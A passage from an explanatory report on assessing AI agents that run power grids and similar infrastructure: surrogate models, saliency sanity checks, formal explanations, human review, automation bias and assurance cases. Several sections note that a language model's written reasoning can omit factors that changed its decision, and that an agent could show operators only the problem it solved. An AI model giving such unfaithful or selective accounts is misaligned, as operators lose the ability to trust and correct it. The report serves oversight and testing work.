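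Engineers need to state the limits of the second prediction, because hardly any reason holds under all conditions. They can then vary the other readings at random within those limits. If 300 independent variations leave the decision unchanged, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of such variations would change it. For a language-model agent, engineers also need to run each variation several times, because the agent may decide differently even when its inputs are the same.

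The test result also depends on how engineers change the voltage. If they edit only the reading for substation 7, they may create a physically impossible state, with a normal voltage next to a very low one. The agent's response to an impossible state is weak evidence of how it behaves in a real one. Engineers can instead change the simulated network, for example by switching on equipment that supports the voltage at substation 7, and rerun the power flow calculation to update every reading. This may also raise the voltage at substation 8, so engineers could no longer attribute a different decision to substation 7 alone. It makes sense to run both tests. Editing one reading is also a realistic test of how the agent responds to a faulty meter.

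Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, made the same distinction for agents that play video games. They studied saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In one game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. When they mirrored the wall in the game, the highlighting did not follow the gap. The map was therefore poor evidence that the agent aims at gaps in general, although this test doesn't show where the agent would have sent the ball.

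In a survey of 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain learning agents, only three of the papers' 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

### When a simple model imitates the agent

A surrogate is a simple model, often a decision tree, that engineers train to imitate a complicated agent. They usually judge it by how often it chooses the same action. This can be misleading if the important states are rare:

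| States | Number tested | Tree agrees with the agent | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 9,750 | 99.5% |
| Emergency | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,870 | 98.7% |

The tree wrongly predicts the agent's behaviour in two out of five emergencies, despite the high overall figure. Even a tree that was wrong in every emergency could still agree with the agent in 97.5 percent of all states. An assessor should therefore ask for separate figures for each type of state, with enough emergencies tested to make the emergency figure reliable.

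A surrogate can also choose the same actions as the agent for different reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to relieve overloads on a simulated 14-node grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. They then trained a 100-leaf decision tree to imitate the network, using only states in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit. Because they excluded ordinary states, those states can't inflate the agreement between the tree and the network, as they could if emergencies were a small share of the data.

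The tree chose the network's top action in 78.3 percent of test states and one of the network's top three in 99.9 percent. Part of this agreement may arise because the network chose two of the 219 actions far more often than the rest. One branch near the top of the tree covers 89.6 percent of the samples and leads to a single action.

Dmitruka and Freivalds then let each controller run the grid in 100 new episodes of up to three weeks:

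| Controller | Episodes that lasted one week | Two weeks | Three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Neural network | 72 | 53 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 |

The tree was a better controller than the network. One likely reason is that the network picked at random among the actions it favoured, while the tree always chose the same action in the same state. But the tree could only outlast the network by behaving differently, so this result is evidence against the tree as an explanation of the network.

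The two controllers also seem to rely on different information. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input to see how much this changed each controller's behaviour. The network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree on how equipment was connected inside the substations. An operator who read the tree might conclude that the network had switched a substation because of an existing connection, when it was mostly responding to an overloaded line. Shuffling gives less reliable results when inputs are correlated, as they are in a grid, so the exact ranking of inputs is uncertain. Still, the difference is too large to treat the tree's rules as an explanation of the network's decisions.

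Some methods for extracting simple policies make this problem worse. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that existing methods can raise the surrogate's reward while ignoring whether it stays consistent with the agent. Its method adds a measure of agreement between the surrogate and the agent to the training feedback, and the paper reports better consistency in the strategy game StarCraft II.

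*Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also mixes the two goals. It extracts a tree from an agent that sheds load when voltages are low, and proposes the tree both as an explanation for dispatchers and as a replacement controller. Each split in an oblique tree can test a combination of several readings, such as a weighted sum of two voltages. The paper reports that the tree performed better than the original agent. If the tree replaces the agent, its rules are the ones that control load shedding, but if the agent stays in charge, the tree's better performance is a reason to check where the two differ.

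An exact description would avoid the problem. Logemann and Veith, in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks*, work on calculating which input regions lead to which outputs, partly motivated by power-grid agents. However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as it does in exact proofs.

### Testing the explanation method

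A method that produces convincing explanations for a good agent might produce equally convincing ones for a broken agent. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this problem. The first replaces a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compares the saliency maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. The second trains a network on images with shuffled labels. The network can memorise the labels but can't learn what a bird or a shoe looks like, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

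Simple gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps stayed almost the same even after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the whole network, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained model. Such a map looks sensible to a person because it outlines the object.

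Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after several layers were randomized, but the map differed from the original in which pixels counted for or against the answer. A reviewer who judged by eye could have missed the change.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. An explanation method can respond to every change in a network and still identify the wrong cause.

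Stability tests instead check whether an explanation stays much the same when nothing relevant has changed. If two states differ only by trivial meter noise and the agent treats them the same way, the explanation shouldn't jump from one substation to another. But stability is worth little by itself, because a useful method must also respond to new weights. A program that always names substation 7 is perfectly stable, and Guided Backpropagation failed the 2018 tests because its explanations stayed stable when the weights changed.

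More recent work scores explanations of controllers directly. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) tested its method on four maps with different obstacles. One score measured how well the influence assigned to each input reflected what the controller actually based its decisions on, and another measured how well the ranking of inputs matched their true effect on the output. XCF had the highest average for both scores on every map. It also imitated the controller more closely than LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model around one decision. XCF's results mostly varied between runs about as much as those of the other methods or less, though some of the other methods varied less in particular cases. The developers were testing their own method, and steering around obstacles is a much smaller problem than running a grid.

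### Proving which inputs suffice

Random variations can support the claim that the agent would have shed load whatever the other readings were, but for some networks engineers can prove it. A formal explanation of an action c in a state v is a set E of inputs that guarantees the action:

f(x) = c for every x ∈ X in which xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ E

An explanation can claim that fixing certain inputs guarantees the agent's action, whatever values the other inputs take. This is the same kind of claim about a network f and a region X that engineers verify when they prove limits on a controller's output, so the same tools can check it. Fixing every input always gives this guarantee, so the useful explanations are minimal ones, which lose the guarantee if any input is removed. A simple procedure for finding one starts with every input fixed and tries releasing each in turn. It keeps an input fixed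 if releasing it would allow a different action.

The procedure might release substation 7 first when applied to the agent that sheds load if either voltage is low. The agent still sheds load because substation 8 remains low, so the explanation is substation 8 alone. If the procedure starts with substation 8, the explanation is substation 7 alone. Both explanations are correct, so a proven explanation may not be the only one. A program also can't release several inputs at once just because each is unnecessary by itself. If it released both substations, the agent might not shed load.

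*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) extended formal explanations to sequences of decisions. The experiments used small agents that moved through a grid, with eight inputs per step. Explaining every step separately required an average of 34 fixed inputs per run. Using the rules that connect one step to the next reduced this to about 18, because fixing an input at one step can determine its value at the next. Both methods took about a second on average. A third method searched for the smallest possible explanation, which averaged seven inputs. It took 39 seconds on average and finished in 99.7 percent of cases.

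In one run of eight steps, five of the 64 input values were enough to guarantee the entire path. Bassan and colleagues also found that common methods without proofs often produced sets of inputs that did not guarantee the agent's actions. Like any closed-loop proof, these explanations depend on rules for how the surroundings respond, which are simple for squares on a board but not for a power grid.

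The proofs take a lot of computation for larger networks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) first explains a smaller, simplified network, built so that any set of inputs that suffices to explain its output also suffices for the original. It then refines this network step by step, shrinking the explanation until it is minimal for the original too.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bounding methods to calculate the joint effect of many inputs, so that whole groups can be safely removed from an explanation at once. On one network that recognises handwritten digits, this reduced the average explanation from about 160 pixels to 114 and the time from 57 seconds to 34. On one traffic-sign network, the explanations grew slightly, from 313 inputs to 333, but took 9 seconds instead of 56. The team, which includes researchers at Airbus, also produced formal explanations for a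 deeper type of image classifier and describes them as the first for such a complex network.

Each of these guarantees allows the other inputs to change only slightly, so it would be of little use in a storm, when voltages can change more. An explanation with 114 inputs is also hard to read, even if the proof needs them all. But a very short explanation can be revealing. If no inputs are needed to guarantee that an agent sheds load, then it sheds load throughout the region X, so no reading explains its choice.

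### A language model's written reasoning

No formal explanation is available for a large language model, but the model can write down its reasons, either while working through a problem before it acts or afterwards when somebody asks. It produces these reasons the way it produces any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match the process that led to the action.

Experiments with general-purpose models have repeatedly found that a hint in the question or an opinion expressed by the user can change a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The reasoning can still be informative, especially for tasks that the model cannot solve without writing out the steps. This evidence seems to justify using written reasoning for ideas about what to test, but not as proof of why an agent acted. It is uncertain how often such omissions would occur in control-room work.

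*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a way to measure how faithful a model's explanations are. The method changes one factor in a prompt, then records whether the model's decision flips and whether its explanation mentions the factor. The explanation passes if it mentions a factor that flipped the decision, or leaves out one that did not.

For example, an engineer could take a request to disconnect a line for maintenance and add the sentence "The plant manager would like this approved today." If the agent now approves a request it had previously referred to a person, the sentence affected the decision, and an explanation that cites only the line loadings fails the test. The engineer could also add an irrelevant sentence about the weather to check whether the agent cites factors that made no difference. Without this second test, an agent could pass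 by mentioning everything in the request.

The paper proposes rewarding models during training for explanations that pass. This could make explanations more faithful, or teach models to mention only the kinds of factors that appeared in training, so the researchers plan to test the trained models on new data and other kinds of change. Someone assessing an infrastructure agent would have a similar reason to keep some test factors secret from its developers.

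Engineers can also compare the agent's stated reasoning with the log. If the agent writes that it checked whether the network could withstand the loss of any single line, the log should contain those calculations. If any are missing, the statement is false. Finding them all shows that the agent ran the calculations, but not that the results affected its decision.

### How explanations could help an assessment

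Explanations can suggest which situations to test. In the study by Dmitruka and Freivalds, the loading of line 11 influenced the network more than any other input. An assessor could therefore run scenarios in which that line is out of service, its meter fails or its rating changes. Atrey and colleagues demonstrated this approach in video games by turning a heat map into a claim and designing a test for it. It is unclear whether anyone has shown that the approach finds more failures in an infrastructure agent than a search program would in the same simulator time.

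Explanations can also reveal that a system relies on a fragile signal, as researchers have demonstrated with image classifiers. Samek and Müller compare such classifiers to Clever Hans, a horse that, around 1900, seemed able to count but was reading the questioner's reactions. The winning program in an image-recognition competition had learned to recognise horses partly from a copyright watermark that appeared on many horse pictures. Nobody noticed for years, until researchers grouped the program's heat maps and found four ways in which it recognised horses, two of them based on the watermark.

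A grid agent could make the same mistake by using the time of day as a substitute for demand. It would then do well on ordinary evenings and badly on a public holiday. In the closest example from a power grid, Dmitruka and Freivalds found that their tree depended on substation connections. They warn that it may do poorly if the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. They found this possible weakness by analysing which inputs mattered, but did not test the tree under such conditions.

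A gate could also use explanations while the agent is running, for example by referring an action to a person if the most influential reading came from a meter that had just failed a quality check. This remains a proposal, and false alarms might make it impractical. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 decisions are unsafe, and the gate flags 60 percent of these and 2 percent of the others. It would flag 60 unsafe decisions and 1,998 safe ones, so people would have to review about 34 flagged decisions to find each unsafe one. If operators try this, an explanation should only be able to add a reason for stopping an action, and should not release one that the power-flow calculation rejects.

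Finally, engineers can compare an agent before and after an update. Both versions may shed load in the same 500 recorded emergencies, but the old one may respond to low voltage and the new one to the time of day. Comparing their influence scores might reveal this difference, which comparing their actions would miss. Dmitruka and Freivalds made a similar comparison of the inputs used by the network and the tree, though these were two kinds of controller, not two versions of one. The 2018 sanity checks also matter here, because a method whose maps stay the same when the whole network is randomized can't be trusted to detect an update. Engineers would also need to run the method several times on the same version to learn how much its scores vary without an update.

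### Agents with explicit decisions from the start

All the methods so far try to recover reasons from an agent that was not built to provide them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) found that most methods for explaining learning agents mimic and simplify a complex model instead of building a simple one. The alternative is to build an agent whose decisions follow from statements that people can read.

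*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a design for explainable robots in the nuclear industry. A belief-desire-intention agent makes the main decisions. It stores its beliefs about its surroundings as logical statements, has long-term goals, and selects from plans engineers wrote in advance. Neural networks do narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images. All information in the robot also goes to a separate explainer, which records the beliefs that triggered each plan.

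One example is a wheeled robot that measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste. While travelling from point A to point B, it detects an obstacle and goes to point C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer can look up the sensor reading, the belief that there was an obstacle, and the rule against collisions. These determined the decision, so the explainer doesn't need to guess or fit a surrogate model.

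The design also lets people ask about actions that the robot has not taken. An inspector might ask why it can't go to a point that is too close to a storage drum. The explainer gives the agent this instruction without moving the robot and reports which rule blocked the plan. An inspector could check the safety rules this way before anyone connects the software to a robot. Some agent languages allow a stronger check, in which a program called a model checker examines every sequence of decisions the agent could make and proves that none of them breaks a stated property.

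Luckcuck and colleagues proposed this but had not yet implemented it. The explanations would be faithful only about the part of the robot that uses logic. If the vision network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the explainer will correctly report the robot's false belief that an obstacle is there. The team suggests also showing the operator the camera image, which lets the operator catch some of these errors but doesn't explain why the network made them.

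Making an agent's decisions readable can also reduce its performance, but the evidence is mixed. Puiutta and Veith describe a method that writes a driving policy as a short, readable program, guided by a neural network that has already learned to drive a simulated race car. The neural network had faster lap times, but the program steered more smoothly, handled noise and blocked sensors better, and did better on tracks not used in training. It used a few meaningful measurements instead of camera images. Many grid control decisions also start from named measurements, such as voltages and line loadings, so they may suit readable programs better than tasks that depend on vision or free text.

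## What a human operator can check

A readable policy protects a plant only if somebody reads it and can act on what they find. TenneT's operators choose among switching strategies, and a gate that rejects a proposal often sends it to a person. That person is part of the system, and engineers can set requirements for human approval as they would for a relay. The operator needs enough time to review the proposal, information the agent did not select, the skill to judge the proposal and the authority to refuse it.

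Human approval protects little if commands can bypass it, and many organisations don't know whether commands can. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of industrial organisations by the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff. It found that 26 percent of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, and respondents were unsure about another 26 percent. The approval must also come from the right person. Plants often approve field changes by phone or radio once someone recognises the caller's voice, and one in five respondents had encountered deepfakes aimed at site staff.

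An operator's authority to reject an agent's proposal depends partly on what happens afterward. Operators will find it hard to say no if they have no fallback controller or if their manager counts every rejection as a delay. If the system carries out a proposal when nobody responds in time, it is acting without human approval.

### How much time a person has

| Decision | Time for a person to respond | What approval can mean |
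|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a faulty line | A fraction of a second | Engineers approve the relay's rule in advance |
| Keeping two aircraft apart | Usually minutes | A controller compares the clearance with their own plan |
| Relieving an overload forecast for later in the day | Up to a day | An operator reruns the calculation and consults colleagues |
| Permitting maintenance tomorrow | Hours, shared among hundreds of requests | A reviewer examines some requests closely |

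Nobody can approve a protection relay's decision as it happens, so operators can only approve its settings beforehand and review its record afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes air traffic control AI that predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead. A controller may have much less time for an individual conflict, and has to watch the rest of the sector as well. Operators have longer with GridOptions, which recommends actions within a 24-hour forecast, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025).

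Maintenance planning seems to allow the most time for review, but how much an operator can check also depends on the number of requests. If CAISO's Genie analyses 500 requests a night, reviewing each one for five minutes would take a person almost 42 hours.

Nuclear safety analysts have a way to estimate whether an operator will finish in time. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, follow American regulatory guidance that treats the time required for a control-room action as a lognormal random quantity with a spread of 0.28. If the median time required is m and the time available is T, then

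P(operator runs out of time) = 1 − Φ( ln(T / m) / 0.28 )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose that checking a switching proposal takes a median of 60 seconds. An operator who has 60 seconds will run out of time in half of all cases. With 90 seconds this falls to about 7 percent, and with 120 seconds to 0.7 percent. The guidance was not designed for reviewing AI proposals, so the spread may be different there, and finishing a check in time doesn't mean reaching the right answer.

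### Why a good reviewer misses rare errors

Suppose half of the agent's proposals in an exercise are wrong. A reviewer spends three minutes on each proposal and catches 90 percent of the errors.

In service, the agent makes 400 proposals in an eight-hour shift, and only 1 in 1,000 is wrong. Careful checks of all 400 would take 20 hours. The reviewer can check 130 carefully and glance at the other 270 for 20 seconds each, which fills the shift exactly. If a glance catches 20 percent of errors, and wrong proposals look no different at first from right ones, the share caught is

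(130 × 0.9 + 270 × 0.2) / 400 ≈ 43 percent

This problem is worse in service, where errors are rarer. Careful checking uncovers one about every 56 hours, compared with about every seven minutes in the exercise. A reviewer who has seen weeks of correct proposals may reasonably conclude that careful checks are a waste of time and cut them to 40 per shift.

| Situation | Wrong proposals caught | Decisions that end in a wrong approval |
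|---|---|---|
| Rate from the exercise | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Busy shift | 43% | about 1 in 1,750 |
| Busy shift, with only 40 careful checks | 27% | about 1 in 1,370 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a safety calculation can't directly use a catch rate from an exercise. They also give a reason to ask people to approve fewer things. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report on AI threats, recommends that software reject values outside equipment limits and cap how fast values can change, and that a person approve safety-related changes. If only 40 of the 400 proposals were safety-related, the reviewer would have 12 minutes for each. This works only if the software that sorts the proposals recognises the dangerous ones.

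### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. People may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. A control-room screen that lets operators approve an action with one click but requires a written justification to refuse it would therefore encourage them to approve actions they should refuse.

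Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent.

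People also rely on AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance, and Swissgrid's staff at first hardly used a tool that the company considered useful. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users accepted wrong advice most often when they rated their trust at 9 or 10, and rejected correct advice most often when they rated it below 5. The correlation between trust and over-reliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task. But the researchers grouped interactions by trust level before calculating the correlation, which probably makes trust look like a better predictor of any single decision than it is.

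An operator needs to know when to trust a tool. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British air traffic control, found that controllers work safely even though their existing tools are not dependable in all circumstances. Controllers learn from daily use and from colleagues where each tool tends to fail and how to work around it. An imperfect AI tool could therefore still be useful.

However, controllers can easily lose that knowledge. What they learned about one version of an agent could mislead them after the supplier retrains it. When an agent takes over routine work, people also lose the practice that taught them how to do it. Experienced staff may slowly forget, and new staff may never learn, so new staff would have to judge the agent's hardest decisions without having made routine ones themselves.

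### Whether explanations improve decisions

An agent's explanation is supposed to help an operator notice when the agent is wrong, but it might instead make the agent's advice more persuasive, even if it accurately describes the agent's reasoning.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues paid online workers to judge whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. About 100 people took part in each condition. They saw immediately whether each answer was right, and could not earn the bonus for high accuracy just by following the AI.

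| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People shown the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the words behind the answer highlighted | 88% |

Working with the AI helped people judge beer reviews, book reviews and questions from law school admission tests, but explaining the AI's answers did not measurably improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve results on the reviews either.

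Most of the benefit may have come from the confidence score. The AI misjudged 8 of the 50 reviews, and 7 of those were among the 25 on which it was least confident, so people knew which reviews to check more carefully. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

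Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make the AI's answers easier to check. For example, a short beer review takes about 17 seconds to judge, with or without highlighting. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and accept the AI's answer when checking isn't worth the effort.

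In one study, people had to choose the right exit from a maze with four possible exits. The largest mazes were 50 squares wide and 50 high, and an AI suggested the right exit 80 percent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation in the form of a highlighted path to the exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The study measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which would be 25 percent if they guessed at random. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, because following a highlighted path takes far less effort than solving a large maze.

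The two results are compatible. An explanation seems to help when checking it is much easier than redoing the task and its errors are easy to see. A power-flow result for one overloaded line might meet both conditions, while a paragraph about the general benefits of a switching plan meets neither. But Vasconcelos et al. built their explanations so that every wrong answer had a visible flaw, and an agent working from wrong data may give an explanation with no visible flaw.

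Neither experiment involved operators, and in both the AI was wrong in about one in every five or six cases. An agent acceptable for control room use should be wrong much less often, so its users would have less reason to stay alert.

Later studies have improved the measurements. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares two ways of explaining cyberattack warnings to drone operators and records their decisions before and after they see the explanation. It measures separately how often people adopt correct advice and how often they keep a correct judgement of their own. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that the operator and the agent disagree 100 times, and one of them is right each time:

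| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right, operator switches to its advice | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Operator right, operator keeps own judgement | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 72 | 78 |

Operators make more correct decisions with display B, but they also accept wrong advice 14 times, compared with 8 times with display A. If the agent's mistakes can black out a town and the operator's mistakes only waste some money, display A is safer.

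### Displays and procedures that help

An operator can check a specific limit more easily than a general rationale. Given the statement "If line 12 fails, line 7 will carry 108 megawatts against a rating of 100", the operator can repeat the calculation and question the rating. "This switching plan improves resilience" gives the operator nothing to look up. The gate should select which limits to show, because an agent could present only the problem it has solved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists this among the possible failures in air traffic control, where an AI may resolve one conflict but introduce another, or lack information that the controller has.

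Project Bluebird has tried specific displays with professional controllers. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. Controllers noticed that Hawk treated a faster aircraft as a risk because it might catch up with a slower one, although it was gaining at only 12 knots. At that rate, closing a gap of 5 nautical miles takes 25 minutes. The display let the controllers see that Hawk was too cautious and why. However, the sessions were meant to improve the displays and don't show whether controllers would catch more unsafe clearances with them.

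*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a timeline on which controllers can replay each conflict, confirm that it was real and see how the agent chose its response. The agent's developers intend the timeline for training and later review, because this much detail would burden controllers during routine work.

Operators can also give their own judgement before seeing the agent's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses this order in an experiment with military cadets and members of the public, who classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile and then see advice from an AI or a human analyst. In a control room, the operator would have to look at the network before seeing the agent's answer, and the record would show whether the operator then changed their own. This takes time, so it suits a random sample of decisions or the few that are hardest to reverse.

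An operator can test how alert reviewers are by inserting proposals that it knows to be wrong. Airport security does the same with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If two of the 400 proposals that the reviewer sees each shift are planted errors, there will be 100 planted errors after 50 shifts. If the reviewer catches 43 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 33 and 53 percent. About 20 real errors would occur over the same period, but nobody would know how many the reviewer had missed.

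Inserted errors must resemble the agent's real mistakes, and separate software must keep them from reaching the equipment if a reviewer approves them. In this example, the insertions also make errors about six times as common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. The measured rate therefore applies only while the insertions continue.

### A gate that watches the operator

Xiao and colleagues propose adjusting an agent's freedom according to the state of the person supervising it. Their design, NuHF-Claw, is for digital nuclear control rooms, where operators work through layers of screens instead of panels of switches. The system converts written emergency procedures into sequences of screen actions. A computer model of human perception, memory and movement then predicts how long the operator will need, and a language model estimates the chance of a mistake under the current conditions.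 A "governance safety gate" combines these estimates into a single measure of risk. When the risk is low, the agent may help with minor navigation between screens, but when it is high, the agent may only suggest actions, and the operator must approve each one.

This keeps the operator in charge, but it requests approval when the system has just predicted that the operator is overloaded or likely to make a mistake, which is when approval is least reliable as a check. Calling in a second person or postponing non-urgent work might protect the plant better.

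The evidence is also thin. The participants, who carried out reactor shutdown procedures on a simulator, were graduate students in nuclear science, not licensed operators. The paper gives their number as three in one place and six in another. Xiao and colleagues report that the model's predicted times closely matched records of the participants' mouse movements, and that its workload estimates agreed with questionnaires. They do not report whether the gate prevented any errors. The language model's assessment can take up to 150 seconds, which is acceptable in a slow procedure but too long in a fast emergency.

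### Running the plant by hand

An operator who refuses an agent's proposal, or switches the agent off, must be able to do the work without it. The 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey (SANS, 2026), which covers industrial control systems and other operational technology, suggests that many plants would struggle to run by hand for long. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that only 15 percent of 696 respondents said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised control. Another 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent did not know.

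The figure measures what respondents believed, not how plants performed in a test. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) describes them as IT and security professionals, who might not know what the plant's operators can do. The question was also about losing the whole central control system in a cyberattack. More organisations could presumably cope with losing only an AI agent, because operators would usually still have their normal screens and commands.

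In another SANS survey, 61 percent of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without their usual control systems. This result looks better, but the question was easier because it did not specify 48 hours.

Managers can be too confident that a plant will keep running through a cyberattack. Every security chief who answered the main survey expected the plant to keep running if the company's IT systems were fully compromised, and 62 percent expected it to run temporarily on manual controls, though the sample of chiefs was smaller than the main sample. The chiefs required IT security staff to attend 83 percent of their discussion-based exercises, but plant managers and front-line operators only 58 percent. Jason Christopher, the survey's author, wrote that "an untested assumption is not a capability." SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a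 year with the people who would actually run the plant by hand.

The same exercises could prepare operators for the loss of an agent. A control room could schedule regular shifts with the agent switched off, and use a simulator for emergencies too dangerous to practise live. Some exercises should begin from the unusual states an agent might leave behind, such as a network with several substations rearranged and lines close to their limits. If operators can't keep the network safe by hand in such a state, the agent's operating domain should exclude that state.

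## Combining the evidence under safety standards and law

Before deploying an agent, a utility might have a proof about the agent's gate, a simulator report, the logs of a shadow trial and a count of the planted errors its reviewers caught. None of these alone shows that the agent is safe to use. An assurance case sets out what they show together, the assumptions behind them and what would disprove the conclusion. Project Bluebird is building one for its digital twin, and the same method works for an agent.

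### A small case for a switching agent

Suppose an agent recommends switching actions on a transmission grid, a gate checks each one, and an operator carries out those that pass. The utility makes this claim:

"Within the operating domain, a switching action recommended by the agent overloads a line no more than once in 1,000 years."

The argument explains why the evidence would support the claim. An overload requires the agent to recommend an unsafe action and the gate to miss it. If the agent recommends one at most once every two years, and the gate misses at most 1 in 500, then

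½ per year × 1/500 = 1/1,000 per year

| Branch | What it has to show | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | The gate calculates each action's effect correctly, and no command can bypass it | Proof or review of the code; attempts to bypass it | The reviewed program is the one in service |
| Data | The currents and ratings the gate uses are close to the true ones | Independent sensors; inspections of lines | No single fault or attacker can alter both sources |
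| Tests | The agent and gate meet the two rates above | Simulations with a hidden true state | The simulator behaves like the grid |
| Operator | A reviewer catches at least a third of the unsafe actions that pass the gate | Planted errors | Real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones |

By the rule of three, six simulated years without an unsafe recommendation would support the first rate, and 1,500 independent unsafe actions, all rejected, would support the second. Each bound has 95 percent confidence, so the utility can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold.

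The operator branch would reduce the overload rate to once in 1,500 years, but the claim deliberately doesn't depend on it. The catch rate for planted errors could be too optimistic, because an error that has passed the gate may look convincing to a person too.

A defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of a case. A recorded overload might contradict the main claim, while a faulty sensor would weaken one piece of evidence. Doubts about the argument are easier to miss, because every piece of evidence may be sound. For example, if the simulator takes its line ratings from the same records as the gate, the 1,500 rejections don't show what the gate would do with a wrong rating. In a good case, engineers record each defeater and either answer it or say that they have no answer.

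### When an assumption is false

Suppose the records list every line's rating as 20 percent higher than it really is. The data branch fails first. The gate then compares correct calculations with the wrong limits. The tests are also unreliable if the simulator used the same records, and the operator can't help much because the control-room screen shows the same ratings.

In Rafy's small test network, a gate with ratings up to 20 percent too high accepted about 30 percent of unsafe actions. At that share, the overload rate would be

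½ per year × 0.30 = 0.15 per year

or about one overload every seven years instead of one in 1,000. The real figure would depend on the grid, but the example shows why the branches of a case can't be treated as separate layers of protection until someone has checked what they share.

Some false assumptions weaken the argument more than others. If reviewers have to handle 400 proposals per shift instead of 40, the operator branch may fail, but the other three still support the claim. If the simulator has no winter storms, the test branch fails only for winter storms, and the utility can exclude them from the operating domain until it has tested the agent in those conditions. If an engineer's login lets the agent send commands directly to breakers, the whole argument fails because it covers only actions that go through the gate.

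Changes to the system also invalidate some of the evidence:

| Branch | After the supplier replaces the agent's model | After the utility builds a new line |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | The code review stands; repeat the bypass tests if the agent has new tools or permissions | Check the gate's new network model |
| Data | Sensor comparisons stand; trace any new data source the agent uses | Verify the new line's rating and sensors |
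| Tests | Repeat the six simulated years and add unsafe actions typical of the new model | Update the simulator and repeat both tests |
| Operator | Measure the catch rate again with errors like the new model's | Train reviewers on the new layout |

The case saves work because most of the evidence about the gate and data still applies when the model is replaced. But the utility has to know when the model changes, so its contract with the supplier should require notice of updates or let the utility keep the old version.

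### Failure targets in IEC 61508

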